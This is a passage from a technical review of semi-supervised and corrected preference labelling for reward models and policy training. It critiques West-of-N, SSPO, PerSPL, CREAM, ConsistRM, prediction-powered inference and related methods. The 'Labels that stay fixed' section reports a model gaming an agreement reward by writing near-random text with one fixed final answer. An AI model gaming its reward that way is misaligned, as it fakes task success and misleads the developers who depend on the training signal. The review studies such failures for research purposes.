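Plain self-training made the reward model slightly worse on all three measures, while West-of-N improved all three. Both methods used new summaries from the policy, so training on the policy's own writing can't explain the difference. Pace and colleagues attribute it to wrong labels on random pairs. That is probably not the whole explanation, because training on best-against-random pairs gave the lowest accuracy in the table, even though the model should label those pairs correctly more often than random pairs.

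Some of the improvement may also come from the labelling model, which compares two summaries directly and so can be more accurate than a model that scores them separately. It agreed with 72.5% of the human answers, the same as the West-of-N student, so the student may just have learned to match its accuracy. But a better labelling model wasn't enough on its own, since West-of-N with N = 2, which is plain self-training, made the student worse.

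In Pace and colleagues' experiments, West-of-N helped at least as much as a similar number of extra human comparisons. Doubling the human data usually adds about one percentage point of accuracy, and West-of-N added up to 2.3. But many of the human comparisons were of text that the policy would rarely write, while the predicted labels covered the policy's own answers, so the result doesn't show that a predicted label is as useful as a human label for the same comparison.

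West-of-N helped less when the labelling model was less accurate, as on conversations rated for helpfulness, where the model's labels matched only 66.9% of human answers. A developer with few or noisy human comparisons, who most needs extra labels, should therefore expect smaller gains from this method.

Pace and colleagues also repeated the procedure by training the policy on the new reward model, sampling fresh summaries from the policy, and labelling the next set of pairs with the latest reward model. This reduced the gain in accuracy on human comparisons but clearly improved the summaries that the reward model picked as best. They argue that the human comparisons are a poor test here because those comparisons cover older text, which no longer resembles what the policy writes. That's plausible, but other models judged the picked summaries, and those summaries would also have scored better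 if each round had moved the policy towards something these models overrate.

### What a diet of easy pairs does to the scores

Training only on extremes has a cost even when every label is right. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study a labeller that never makes mistakes. They work out what a reward model would learn from unlimited data if the best and the worst answer came from separate pools of N, which becomes a close match for best-against-worst pairs as N grows. Let F be the share of the policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer, and F′ the same share for a weaker answer. The difference between their scores then grows roughly as

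N × [ ln(F / F′) + ln((1 − F′) / (1 − F)) ]

The bracket is about 1.1 for an answer at the 75th percentile and one at the median. With N = 8, the reward model would give the better answer more than a 99.9% chance of winning, even if annotators could barely tell the two apart. The order is right, but the size of the gap depends on N, not on how strongly people prefer the better answer. Including human comparisons in the training mix should limit this exaggeration.

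A larger N also leaves out comparisons between middling answers. Pukdee and colleagues show that this makes the reward model harder to fit, while the wider score differences make it easier. In an artificial task, a larger N gave better accuracy when there were few comparisons, but with 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to ten percentage points. On real prompts, a larger N also helped when there were few comparisons, and it never did worse than a smaller one, so they did not see the harm from leaving out middling answers there.

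The evidence of harm is stronger when a language model trains directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) used an existing reward model to pick the best and worst answers in each pool, then trained the policy on them with direct preference optimization (DPO). Larger pools often made the policy worse. With 400 answers per prompt, it won 42.0% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test that uses an AI judge and corrects for answer length. When they paired the best of the 400 with the worst of five instead, it won 49.1%.

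The pairs of extremes also gave the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. The best training pairs were easy, but less so than these. Pairs that were too close did even worse than the extremes. In tests with 200 answers per prompt, pairing a very good answer with a fairly good one lowered the win rate to 34.6%.

### Labelling one answer at a time

West-of-N needs many answers to the same prompt, but datasets for teaching a language model to follow instructions usually have only one per prompt. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* introduces SSPO, a method that labels each of these single answers as good or bad. The score r of an answer is the average log-probability that the policy gives to its words, multiplied by a constant, so SSPO needs no separate reward model.

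SSPO compares this score with a threshold δ. To set δ, it fits one smooth curve to the scores of the winning answers in the human comparisons and another to those of the losing answers, then picks the point that would misclassify the fewest answers. By default, this is where the two curves cross. An answer counts as good if it scores above δ and bad otherwise. The loss for a good answer is −ln σ(r − δ), where σ is the logistic function, as if it had beaten a hypothetical answer that scored δ.

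The method labels every answer, however uncertain. An answer just above the threshold gets an upward push of almost 0.5, and one just below gets a downward push of almost 0.5. Answers further from the threshold get weaker pushes, so the method trains hardest on the labels most likely to be wrong.

A theorem in the paper states that, with high probability, a threshold can separate all the winners in the human comparisons from all the losers if the two groups' average scores are far enough apart. The required distance is large. With 611 comparisons, a 95% guarantee, and scores that follow a bell curve, the averages must be about nine standard deviations apart. The theorem covers only the answers that people compared, not the ones that SSPO labels.

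To limit early mistakes, SSPO follows a curriculum. The weight of the human comparisons at training step t is

weight = max(smallest weight, exp(−λt))

and the predicted labels get the rest. The human comparisons start with all the weight and gradually lose it. The smallest weight is their share of the data, which is 2.9% with 611 comparisons and 20,786 single answers.

With those data, Mistral-7B reached an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 26.7% using SSPO, compared with 18.2% using the best competing method. With ten times as many comparisons, the win rates were 30.0% and 19.1%. On Llama-3-8B, SSPO had no advantage with the smaller set (14.8% against 14.9%) but a clear one with the larger set (20.7% against 16.7%).

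A control experiment in the paper's appendix shows that the labels contributed little to these gains. It trained Mistral with DPO on the same human comparisons and also taught it to imitate every single answer as if it were good. Mistral reached 26.5% with the smaller set and 29.5% with the larger one, so sorting the answers into good and bad added only 0.2 and 0.5 points. Most of the improvement came from training on more well-written text. The curriculum also made only a small difference, since Mistral reached 26.0% and 29.3% with equal weights throughout.

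An artificial test in the same paper, where the task was to prefer the shorter of two words, looks more favourable. With ten comparisons, SSPO was right 84.1% of the time, against 76.2% for the best alternative. But SSPO also scored 75.7% when half of the ten labels were reversed. On average, such labels carry no information about the rule, so something else must have produced much of that accuracy, perhaps luck or a tendency the model already had.

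### Making scores comparable between prompts

A single threshold makes sense only if a score means the same thing for every prompt, and ordinary comparisons don't ensure this. In the earlier example from *PerSPL*, the answers to one prompt score 101 and 100, and the answers to another score 1 and 0. A threshold of 50 would label the first prompt's losing answer good and the second prompt's winning answer bad.

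Comparing each winner with each loser, including across prompts, gives four comparisons, of which three are correct. Subtracting each pair's average from its two scores changes the scores in both pairs to 0.5 and −0.5, which makes all four comparisons correct.

*PerSPL* encourages this during training by adding a penalty to the loss for each human comparison:

penalty = 0.01 × ((winner's score + loser's score) / 2)²

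The penalty doesn't act directly on the difference between the two scores, so it hardly affects how the model ranks answers to one prompt. The paper also proves that the average loss on comparisons across prompts exceeds the ordinary loss by at most a quarter of the variance of the pair averages. In the example, that variance is 2,500 before centring and zero afterwards.

Centring assumes that every pair has about the same average quality. If one prompt received two excellent answers and another received two terrible ones, the penalty would pull both averages towards zero, and the loser of the excellent pair could end up with a "bad" label. SSPO has a similar weakness because it also learns its threshold from winners and losers, and winning a comparison shows only that an answer was the better of two.

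*PerSPL* learns a separate set of preferences for each user, so the same answer can be good for one person and bad for another. After centring the scores, it converts them to probabilities with a curve that can only rise as the score rises. It fits this curve only to comparisons the user labelled, never to predicted labels, so earlier predictions can't directly raise the stated confidence. However, the reward model was trained on those same comparisons and probably separates their winners from their losers better than it would for new answers, so the stated confidence may still be too high.

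The method then labels an answer as good if its probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8, labels it as bad if the probability falls below one minus that threshold, and otherwise leaves it unlabelled. Because the reward model restarts from random weights in each round, a mistake from an earlier round can carry over only through the predicted labels.

Leaving out doubtful answers improved accuracy surprisingly little. On simulated users, a threshold of 0.5, at which the model labels nearly every comparison, lowered accuracy by 0.19 percentage points.

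### Results for real users

Two of the tests in *PerSPL* use real people's comparisons. For 38 active Chatbot Arena users, half of them treated as new, the method correctly predicted 83.0% of existing users' choices and 81.0% of new users' choices, compared with 81.3% and 78.4% for the best competing method overall. Each existing user had supplied 25 comparisons and each new user 12.

The other test uses 40 people who compared Reddit summaries, and it also shows what each part of the method contributes. The table gives the accuracy when existing users had supplied 100 or 150 comparisons and new users had supplied 50.

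| Training | Existing users, 100 | New users | Existing users, 150 | New users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons only | 69.5% | 69.7% | 69.0% | 69.6% |
| plus centring | 69.4% | 69.5% | 69.1% | 70.3% |
| plus predicted labels, no centring | 63.7% | 68.6% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| plus both | 70.7% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 70.3% |

Without centring, the predicted labels lowered accuracy for both new and existing users. With centring, they added 1.3 and 1.8 points of accuracy for existing users but only 0.6 and 0.0 for new ones.

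The gains also depend on where the unlabelled answers come from. In a test on simulated users with a fifth of their choices reversed, predicted labels added 3.2 points when the unlabelled answers came from the same language models as the labelled ones, but 0.7 points when they came from two other language models.

### The skipped pair stays unanswered

Suppose an annotator skips a pair of summaries because they seem equally good. West-of-N can generate 64 new summaries of the same post and label the best and worst, but the annotator's view of the original pair remains unknown. The new pair is also unlikely to resemble the original. The best and worst of N summaries both fall in the middle half of the quality range only if all N do, which has a 25% chance for N = 2, 0.4% for N = 8, and practically zero for N = 64.

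Labelling single answers has the same limit. *PerSPL* removed ties from the Chatbot Arena data before training and testing, and warns that filtering by confidence can overrepresent easy answers.

Easy pairs could still help indirectly by producing a reward model that judges close pairs better. The Reddit results somewhat support this. West-of-N raised accuracy by 1.6 points on all human answers and by 1.7 on the confident ones, so the improvement wasn't confined to pairs that people found clear. But annotators had answered all of these pairs, and the pairs they skip may be harder.

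Pace and colleagues suggest that human answers to close pairs may still be useful even when noisy. Keeping only the most confident predicted labels improved their reward models further, whereas Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found that keeping only the most confident human labels made theirs worse. One possible reason for the difference is that the filter left too few human labels. Another is that even an unsure person labels close pairs more accurately than the labelling model. If the second reason is right, human answers are most useful for the pairs that West-of-N avoids.

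## Checking a prediction against another model or an earlier version

Researchers have also tried checking a predicted label against a second prediction. The second prediction can come from the same reward model on a slightly altered copy of the pair, from an earlier version of the model, or from a different model. If the two predictions match, they treat the label as more reliable.

As with several reward models trained on the same answers, a match is worth little if the two sources share their mistakes.

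### Altered copies of a pair

SURF's cropping assumes that a small change to a segment leaves the annotator's preference the same. Kang and colleagues argue that this often fails for comparisons, a problem they call the similarity trap. Their driving example also includes a third car, which swerves but hits nobody. An annotator would prefer it to the car that hits the pedestrian, but not to the nearly identical car that avoids the pedestrian. The two comparisons look nearly the same but have opposite answers, which violates Wei and colleagues' condition that slight alterations almost never change the correct label. Training a reward model to give both comparisons the same answer teaches it to ignore whether the car hits the pedestrian.

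Their method, STRAPPER, keeps the consistency training but adds a penalty that pushes predictions away from even odds. For each pair, it draws the label of an unrelated pair, m′, and subtracts the loss on that label:

loss = L(A, B, m) − L(A, B, m′)

The unrelated label carries no information about A and B, so the model shouldn't fit it. The first part of the loss pushes the score difference by m − p and the second by p − m′, for a total push of m − m′. If the two positions win equally often, m′ averages 0.5. The table shows the average push when the student model gives A a 60% chance.

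| Label | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label for A | towards A, 0.4 | towards A, 0.5 |
| Soft label, 60% for A | none | towards A, 0.1 |
| Tie | towards B, 0.1 | none |

With the penalty, the push on the prediction depends only on the label, so it doesn't fade as the model becomes more confident. Even a soft label of 60% pushes the prediction towards certainty. This removes false ties, as Kang and colleagues intend, but it can't show which clip has the car that hit the pedestrian. If the labelling model gives that clip a 51% chance of winning, training pushes the student's prediction towards 100%. True ties also no longer pull the two scores together.

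Kang and colleagues first tested three standard consistency methods without the penalty. They altered each segment by multiplying the robot's recorded state by a random factor between 0.995 and 1.005. These methods did at least as well as plain predicted labels on two walking tasks but did poorly on two robot-arm tasks. With the penalty, STRAPPER matched or beat PEBBLE and SURF on four arm tasks, but the penalty lowered performance on the walking tasks.

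They attribute the difference to the precision each task needs, since a tiny error can ruin a grasp but rarely ruins a step. This is plausible, because if a robot hand is 60 cm from the origin, the random factor would shift it by up to 3 mm, which could decide whether it catches a handle. But the evidence is learning curves from three runs per task with simulated annotators. The STRAPPER runs also used SURF's cropping, so the improvement on the arm tasks may not come from the penalty alone.

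### The previous round as a second opinion

A language model can also rank its own answers and train on the ranking, acting as both policy and reward model. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, compare each ranking with the one that the previous round's model gives. They reason that if two answers are about equally good, their order is mostly noise and will change from round to round. Each round works as follows:

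1. The current model writes five answers to each prompt.
2. A program scores each answer by how much likelier it has become since the start of training, and ranks the five.
3. It ranks the same five answers again with the previous round's model.
4. It counts how many of the ten possible pairs have the same order in both rankings. The average share over all prompts is the agreement rate, C.
5. The model trains with DPO on the best answer against the worst, using the soft label (C, 1 − C).

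If C is 0.9, training pushes the model's confidence in the best answer towards 90% and no further. But every prompt in the round gets the same label, however closely the two rankings match. In the first round, the agreement rate was below 0.2 for 14% of prompts and above 0.8 for 5%.

That breakdown averages 0.39, but elsewhere the paper gives 0.73 for the same round. If 0.39 is right, the soft label favoured the answer that the current model ranked worst.

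Wang and colleagues tested the method on five sets of science, common-sense and arithmetic questions. The table shows average accuracy after two rounds. The outside reward model in the last row also had access to correct answers from the tests' training sets.

| Training | Llama-3 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 80.2% | 49.4% |
| Hard labels | 80.7% | 40.1% |
| Labels softened by a fixed amount | 81.3% | 50.0% |
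| Labels softened by the agreement rate (CREAM) | 83.4% | 50.5% |
| Labels from an outside reward model | 82.1% | 59.4% |

For Llama-2, softening the labels prevented a large drop, but a fixed amount worked almost as well as one based on measured agreement. For Llama-3, using the measured agreement added about two points. The benefit grew with more rounds. After five rounds, Llama-3 had fallen to 68.6% with hard labels but was still at 82.7% with CREAM.

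The previous version is a poor independent check. By the second round, the two rankings agreed on 92% of pairs, while the model ranked no more than 70% of test pairs correctly. Two models that are each right 70% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would agree on only 58% of pairs. At 92% agreement, about 28% of the shared answers would be wrong, compared with 30% without any check. This estimate is rough because the agreement and accuracy figures come from different sets of pairs.

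Wang and colleagues also measured agreement with the outside reward model instead of the previous version. After one round, this raised Llama-2's average from 48.8% to 50.2% but made almost no difference to Llama-3 (81.7% and 81.6%). The independent check seems to have helped the weaker model more.

### Remembering earlier labels

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, keep a record of every label that a pair has received. Their reward model is a language model that writes a critique of two responses and then names the better one. It judges each pair eight times. A vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as −1, and v is the average of the eight. The average of the pair's earlier labels, on the same scale, is h. The new label is

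label = sign of (v + h)

The pair is labeled A if the sum is positive and B if it is negative. If the sum is zero, the pair gets no label for now. The model receives a reward of 1 for each vote that matches the label and −1 for each that doesn't. A matching vote receives another 0.1 if its critique closely resembles the others.

This makes the first label hard to overturn. Suppose a pair has received the label A once, so h is 1. If five of the next eight votes go to B, v is −0.25 and the label is still A. If all eight go to B, h + v is zero, so the pair becomes unlabelled, and the label can change to B only on a later pass. The memory prevents labels from changing suddenly, but it also makes early mistakes harder to correct.

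The table shows the average score of Qwen3-8B on five tests of how well a reward model picks the better response.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9 |
| Human labels | 72.5 |
| Majority of the current votes | 71.7 |
| Current votes and memory | 72.2 |
| Current votes, memory and critique bonus (ConsistRM) | 73.5 |
| ConsistRM without memory | 70.4 |
| ConsistRM without current votes | 72.3 |

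Removing the memory hurt the model most, leaving it slightly worse than before training, while removing the current votes hurt it much less. If the formula otherwise stayed the same, the version without current votes kept each pair's first label permanently, so fixed labels worked better than labels that changed with the model.

ConsistRM also beat training on human labels, but only ConsistRM used the critique bonus. Without the bonus, the two were about equal. Training with votes and memory scored 72.2 against 72.5 for human labels on this model, and 70.3 against 69.8 on the smaller Qwen3-4B.

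The share of correct labels rose from 80.25% to 91.5% during training. When Liang and colleagues removed the pairs whose labels contradicted the human ones, the average score fell only from 73.5 to 73.3. The remaining mistakes were apparently too few or too scattered to affect the score much.

Liang and colleagues describe the method as free of human annotation, but they used human labels to choose the training pairs. They discarded every pair the model judged correctly in all eight runs. A developer without human labels couldn't tell those pairs from the ones the model judged wrongly all eight times.

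They also tested whether the model picked the better response regardless of which one was shown first. This check avoids the similarity trap, because swapping two responses can't change which is better. Qwen3-4B averaged 59.9 on two tests before training, 61.3 after training on human labels and 65.2 with ConsistRM.

### Labels that stay fixed

More direct evidence for keeping labels fixed comes from maths problems, which have correct answers, rather than from preferences. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem. They used the most common final answer as the label and rewarded every solution that reached it. The model relabelled the problems as it learned.

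At first, rewarding the model when its solutions agreed worked about as well as training on the true answers, and at its best it roughly doubled the model's accuracy on separate tests. On a set of 17,398 competition problems, however, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, just as the reward for agreement jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem, which earned the highest possible reward because its solutions always agreed.

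Shafayat and colleagues found that training stayed stable when an unchanging model produced all the labels in advance. Because the labels were fixed, the model under training could no longer earn more reward just by making its answers agree with one another. However, fixed labels still contain mistakes, and they don't improve as the model learns. Another option is to stop training before the collapse, which requires a small set of problems with known answers.

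A reward model that writes out its choice could fail in a similar way by always naming the first response. All eight votes in ConsistRM would then agree, but swapping the order of the responses would expose the problem. A bias toward longer responses would be harder to catch, because the model would choose the same response in either order.

### Labels from another source

A different model might catch mistakes that every version of the reward model shares. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model, but only to justify the reward model's predictions, not to check them. The reward model predicts the preferred response in an unlabelled pair, and the second model writes a justification for that choice. To reduce errors, a program takes the majority of several predictions and discards labels below a confidence threshold. It also removes examples whose justifications are missing,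 too long or badly formatted.

The votes and the threshold both depend on the reward model's own judgement. The second model has learned to justify whichever label it receives, so it can write a convincing case for the worse response. With Llama-3.1-8B, GRAM-R² scored 10.1 points higher than an ordinary model that outputs a score on RM-Bench, a test for reward models. But the method also generates justifications for a million pairs that already have labels, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the error checks.

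In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) derive preference labels from a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They start with 500 human-labelled pairs and record the activations from three layers near the middle of the network at the end of each response. They then fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of these numbers that separates preferred from rejected responses. They use the probe to score both responses in up to 50,000 unlabelled pairs and label the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred.

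The table compares the accuracy of these labels with that of three alternatives on three preference datasets. The small model is Qwen3-0.6B and the large one is Qwen3-14B.

| Source of the labels | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the small model | 49.6% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Probe on the small model | 57.7% | 75.3% | 62.1% |
| Small model fine-tuned on the same 500 pairs | 56.5% | 85.5% | 57.2% |
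| Asking the large model | 47.2% | 89.9% | 71.2% |

The small model's stated choices were no more accurate than chance, but its activations contained useful information about which response people preferred. Human annotators agree only about 63% of the time on HH-RLHF, so 57.7% accuracy is a better result than it would be on a dataset where annotators usually agree.

An accuracy of 57.7% is still far below the earlier rough break-even of 85%, but that figure applied when few answers were missing. Here there are a hundred predicted labels for each human one. Among 50,000 predicted labels, the right ones outnumber the wrong ones by 7,700 and can outweigh them if the mistakes are scattered.

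Galatolo and Beloucif compared DPO on the probe's labels with DPO on the 500 human labels alone, using HH-RLHF and an AI judge. The probe's labels gave better results for four of five models, though the lead for one was only 0.4 points. The largest lead was for Qwen3-14B, where the model trained on the probe's labels won 47.0% of comparisons and lost 28.6%. DPO on human labels alone became the better method at somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 labels.

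The probe never trains on its own labels, so its mistakes can't grow from round to round. It can still learn a false pattern from the 500 answers, such as a preference for longer answers that happened to fit them.

Another result in the paper is a reason to be cautious about using other language models as judges. On PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people with diverse backgrounds, a pretrained model's average activations differed clearly between preferred and rejected responses. The difference was much smaller or absent in the version that its developer had trained to follow instructions and preferences. Two models trained on the same mainstream preferences could therefore agree on a response that a particular group of users would reject.

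### When the majority is wrong

More votes can make a label more stable without making it more correct. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each run of the model is right 40% of the time. The majority is right 27% of the time with nine votes and about 2% of the time with 101. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proves a general version of this result. More votes reduce chance variation between samples, but they can't correct a model whose most common answer is wrong. The paper adds that such an error generally can't be detected without outside information.

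In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on labels from its own answers to 30 competition maths problems. Its answers to each problem became almost unanimous while its accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. That drop is tiny, and a multiple-choice maths test with 1,351 questions gives stronger evidence. The table shows five models' accuracy before and after they trained on their own majority votes.

| Model | Before | After |
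|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 39.5% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.5% | training collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.6% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 55.2% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.4% | 76.1% |

Self-training on votes improved the two models with the highest starting accuracy and made the other three worse.

The paper's own method makes smaller updates when the votes are split. It also stores the model's answers to a problem once they become unanimous, and returns to them if a later majority disagrees. With this method, Qwen2.5-1.5B rose to 45.3% on the same test instead of falling to 10.9%. As in ConsistRM, earlier answers seem to steady the training, but a unanimous answer can still be wrong.

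Like the 2025 collapse, these results concern reasoning answers, not preferences. When a problem has many possible answers, the wrong ones scatter, so the right one can win the vote with far fewer than half of the runs. On 83 competition problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 22.0% of the time, yet training on majority votes raised this to 33.6%. A preference comparison has only two options, so all the wrong votes go to the same one. If a reward model is right in fewer than half of its runs on a pair, the majority will usually be wrong, and more runs will make the wrong label look more reliable.

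## Correcting predicted labels with a sample of human answers

Human answers can reveal mistakes that confidence thresholds and agreement between models miss. If people answer a random sample of the pairs, a developer can measure how far off the model's guesses are on that sample and correct its guesses on the other pairs by the same amount.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (PPI). Survey statisticians have used similar corrections since at least the 1970s, as Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*.

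### Adding the average gap

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would prefer language model A's answers to language model B's. A reward model scores A's answer higher in 64% of 10,000 pairs. People then judge 500 more pairs from the same source. On these, the reward model scores A's answer higher 61% of the time, while people prefer it 55% of the time. The reward model therefore overstates A's share by 6 points, and the corrected figure is 64 − 6 = 58%.

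With N unanswered pairs and n answered ones, and counting each choice of A as 1 and each choice of B as 0, the formula is

corrected share = average guess on the N unanswered pairs + average of (human answer − guess) on the n answered pairs

This estimate is unbiased however poor the model is. Both sets of pairs come from the same source, so the model's average guess is the same in both, apart from chance. The guesses cancel out on average, leaving the average human answer. If the model always guessed A, the estimate would be 100% + (55% − 100%) = 55%, which is the human result.

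The answered pairs must be representative of all the pairs, and the reward model must not have trained on them. If the model had memorised the 500 answers, there would be no gap on those pairs, so the correction would be zero even if the model's other guesses were badly wrong. A developer with few answers can train on some of them, measure the gap on the rest, and then repeat with the two groups swapped.

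Although a poor model doesn't bias the result, it does make it noisier:

variance = variance of the guesses ÷ N + variance of (human answer − guess) ÷ n

If the reward model agrees with people on 80% of the answered pairs, the corrected share has a standard error of about 2.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the 500 human answers alone. If they agree on only 70%, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so the developer would do better to ignore the model's guesses. In this example, the guesses start to help at about 76% agreement. Adding more guesses makes little difference, because most of the noise comes from the 500 answered pairs. At 80% agreement, an unlimited number of guesses would lower the standard error from 2.04 to 1.98 points.

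The uncorrected 64% has a standard error of only 0.5 points, far smaller than the corrected figure's, but this measures its precision as an estimate of the reward model's predictions, not of human preferences.

### Giving the guesses less weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) remove the risk of losing precision in *PPI++* by giving the guesses a weight λ:

corrected share = average human answer + λ × (average guess on the unanswered pairs − average guess on the answered pairs)

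A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the guesses. The part in brackets is zero on average, so the result stays unbiased for any fixed weight, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) also points out. The weight with the least noise is

best λ = covariance of guess and human answer ÷ ((1 + n/N) × variance of the guesses)

The table gives the standard errors for the example, in percentage points.

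| Agreement with people | Human answers alone | Guesses at full weight | Guesses at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 (λ = 0.6) |
| 70% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 (λ = 0.4) |

At 80% agreement, the estimate becomes 55 + 0.6 × (64 − 61) = 56.8%, which is about as precise as an estimate from 750 human answers without guesses. At 70% agreement, the guesses still add about as much precision as 80 extra human answers would.

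Using the guesses with the best weight is never worse than ignoring them, but the developer has to estimate that weight, usually from the same few human answers. *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves that PPI++ can then do worse than using the human answers alone, unless the guesses correlate strongly enough with those answers. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *ABC-Align* as one reason to look beyond unbiased methods.

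### How many human answers the guesses can replace

With unlimited guesses, given the best weight, each human answer is worth 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²) human answers without guesses, where ρ is the correlation between guesses and human answers. At 80% agreement in the example, ρ is about 0.6, so each human answer is worth about 1.55.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a limit on this saving in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. They consider using one model to judge how often another is right. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many of the judge's guesses it uses.

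Suppose a new reward model picks people's preferred answer on 90% of pairs, and the developer checks it with an older model that is also right on 90%. In the best case, the two models err on different pairs, so the older model catches all of the new model's mistakes but also flags an equal number of its correct choices. The squared correlation is then 0.44, and each human label is as informative as 1.8 labels used alone. As both models approach perfect accuracy, this figure rises toward a limit of 2.

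In tests on a multiple-choice exam and a set of chat questions, Dorner and colleagues found savings above this limit only when the best available models judged much weaker ones. The result matters most for new models, which may be better than any model available to judge them.

They also show why a high agreement rate can't replace the correction. A judge that agrees with people on 80% of pairs can be off by as much as 20 points in either direction if all its mistakes favour the same side. A developer who relied on agreement alone would need a rate above 99% to rank models that differ by two points.

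### Putting the correction into the training loss

Training a reward model also involves averages, because each step adds up the pushes from many pairs. *PPI++* applies the same correction to the loss:

corrected loss = loss on human answers + λ × (loss on predicted labels for unanswered pairs − loss on predicted labels for answered pairs)

The model trains towards the predicted labels on the unanswered pairs and away from them on the answered ones. In the earlier example, 40 wrong predicted labels for B lowered the probability of A from 70% to 14%. If the labelling model also predicts B for the ten pairs that people answered, the two terms in brackets cancel and the probability of A stays at 70%.

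The correction acts on averages, so it doesn't identify which labels are wrong. It can also make training unstable. At full weight, an answered pair pushes the score difference by m − m̂, the human label minus the predicted one. The push is zero when the labels match; otherwise it has strength 1 towards the human's choice and never weakens. A large network that could change this pair's scores without affecting others would keep lowering its loss forever by moving the score difference further in that direction.

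Xia and colleagues rule this out in their theory by assuming that rewards stay within fixed limits. Their method, DB-DPO, corrects AI-generated labels while training a policy directly with DPO:

loss = DPO loss on the AI's labels − average of w × (DPO loss with the AI's label − DPO loss with the human label)

The average covers the pairs that people labeled. The weight w is needed because these pairs often come from an old dataset, while the AI labels the policy's own answers. If the policy is twice as likely as the dataset's source to write each of the two answers, w is 2 × 2 = 4. In practice, w is estimated with a classifier trained to distinguish the dataset's pairs from the policy's.

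Xia and colleagues tested DB-DPO with three AI judges they had deliberately biased towards the first option, longer summaries, or text to which the judge itself assigned a high probability. Clean labels covered 20% of the data. The table shows how often the trained policy's text beat a comparison text.

| Task | AI labels that match the clean ones | Mixed labels, no correction | DB-DPO | All labels clean |
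|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 63.0% | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 63.1% | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 67.1% | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap to fully clean labels. It also needed fewer clean labels. On summaries, DB-DPO with 10% clean labels won 73.4% of comparisons, while uncorrected training with 30% won 72.5%. The weight w contributed only 0.6 points to DB-DPO's win rate.

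However, the clean labels came from other AI models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, which also judged the summaries and dialogue. When a GPT model not used in training judged them instead, the gains were 2.2 points on summaries and 1.6 on dialogue, the latter within the margin of error. The comparison also lacks a policy trained on the clean labels alone, so the results show that correcting biased labels is better than leaving them uncorrected, but not that it is better than leaving the missing labels unfilled.

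### Combining a preference model with reweighted answers

In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) correct an estimate of how often people would prefer the policy's answers to those of a reference policy, usually the model before preference training. They use the corrected estimate as the training goal.

Their data consist of prompts, each with two answers from the reference policy, Y₁ and Y₂, and a human choice Z, which is 1 for Y₁ and 0 for Y₂. The policy writes a new answer y to the prompt. Nobody has compared y with either recorded answer, so a preference model g predicts the result. Its error on the recorded pair then corrects the prediction:

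estimate = ½ [g(y, Y₁) + g(y, Y₂)] + ½ (w₁ − w₂) × (Z − g(Y₁, Y₂))

Here g gives the probability that the first of its two input answers is preferred, and w₁ and w₂ are the policy's probabilities of writing Y₁ and Y₂, each divided by the reference's probability of writing the same answer.

Suppose the policy is twice as likely as the reference to write Y₁ and half as likely to write Y₂, and g gives Y₁ a 70% chance of winning. If the person chooses Y₁, the correction is ½ × 1.5 × 0.3 = +0.225. If the person chooses Y₂, it is ½ × 1.5 × (−0.7) = −0.525. If people choose Y₁ 70% of the time, the corrections average zero. If they choose it only half the time, the corrections average −0.15 and lower the policy's estimated win rate.

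The estimate is called doubly robust because, with enough data, it is correct if either the preference model or the weights are correct. If the preference model is correct, the corrections average zero whatever the weights are, and if it is wrong, corrections with the correct weights remove its error. Neither the estimate nor this guarantee requires the Bradley–Terry formula.

Training maximises the estimate minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The weights can become very large when the policy favours an answer that the reference rarely wrote, so Xu and colleagues clip them. Clipping makes training more stable, but the clipped weights are incorrect, and the result depends more on the preference model. They report that their method outperforms leading alternatives.

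Xia and colleagues extend the idea to an AI judge and human comparisons from a different source. Compared with no correction, their version, DIPO, raised the win rate on summaries from 65.6% to 69.8% with Haiku as the judge, but lowered it slightly, from 67.7% to 67.0%, with GPT as the judge. Adding an estimate based only on the clean labels raised the win rates to 75.8% and 72.2%. This extra term also halves the effective penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which may explain some of the improvement.

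### Accepting some bias for less noise

An unbiased correction can only be as precise as the human sample allows, which is a serious limit when human answers are scarce. Frankel and colleagues argue that a small bias is then worth accepting. Their method combines three gradients, which are the directions in which different labels would move the model:

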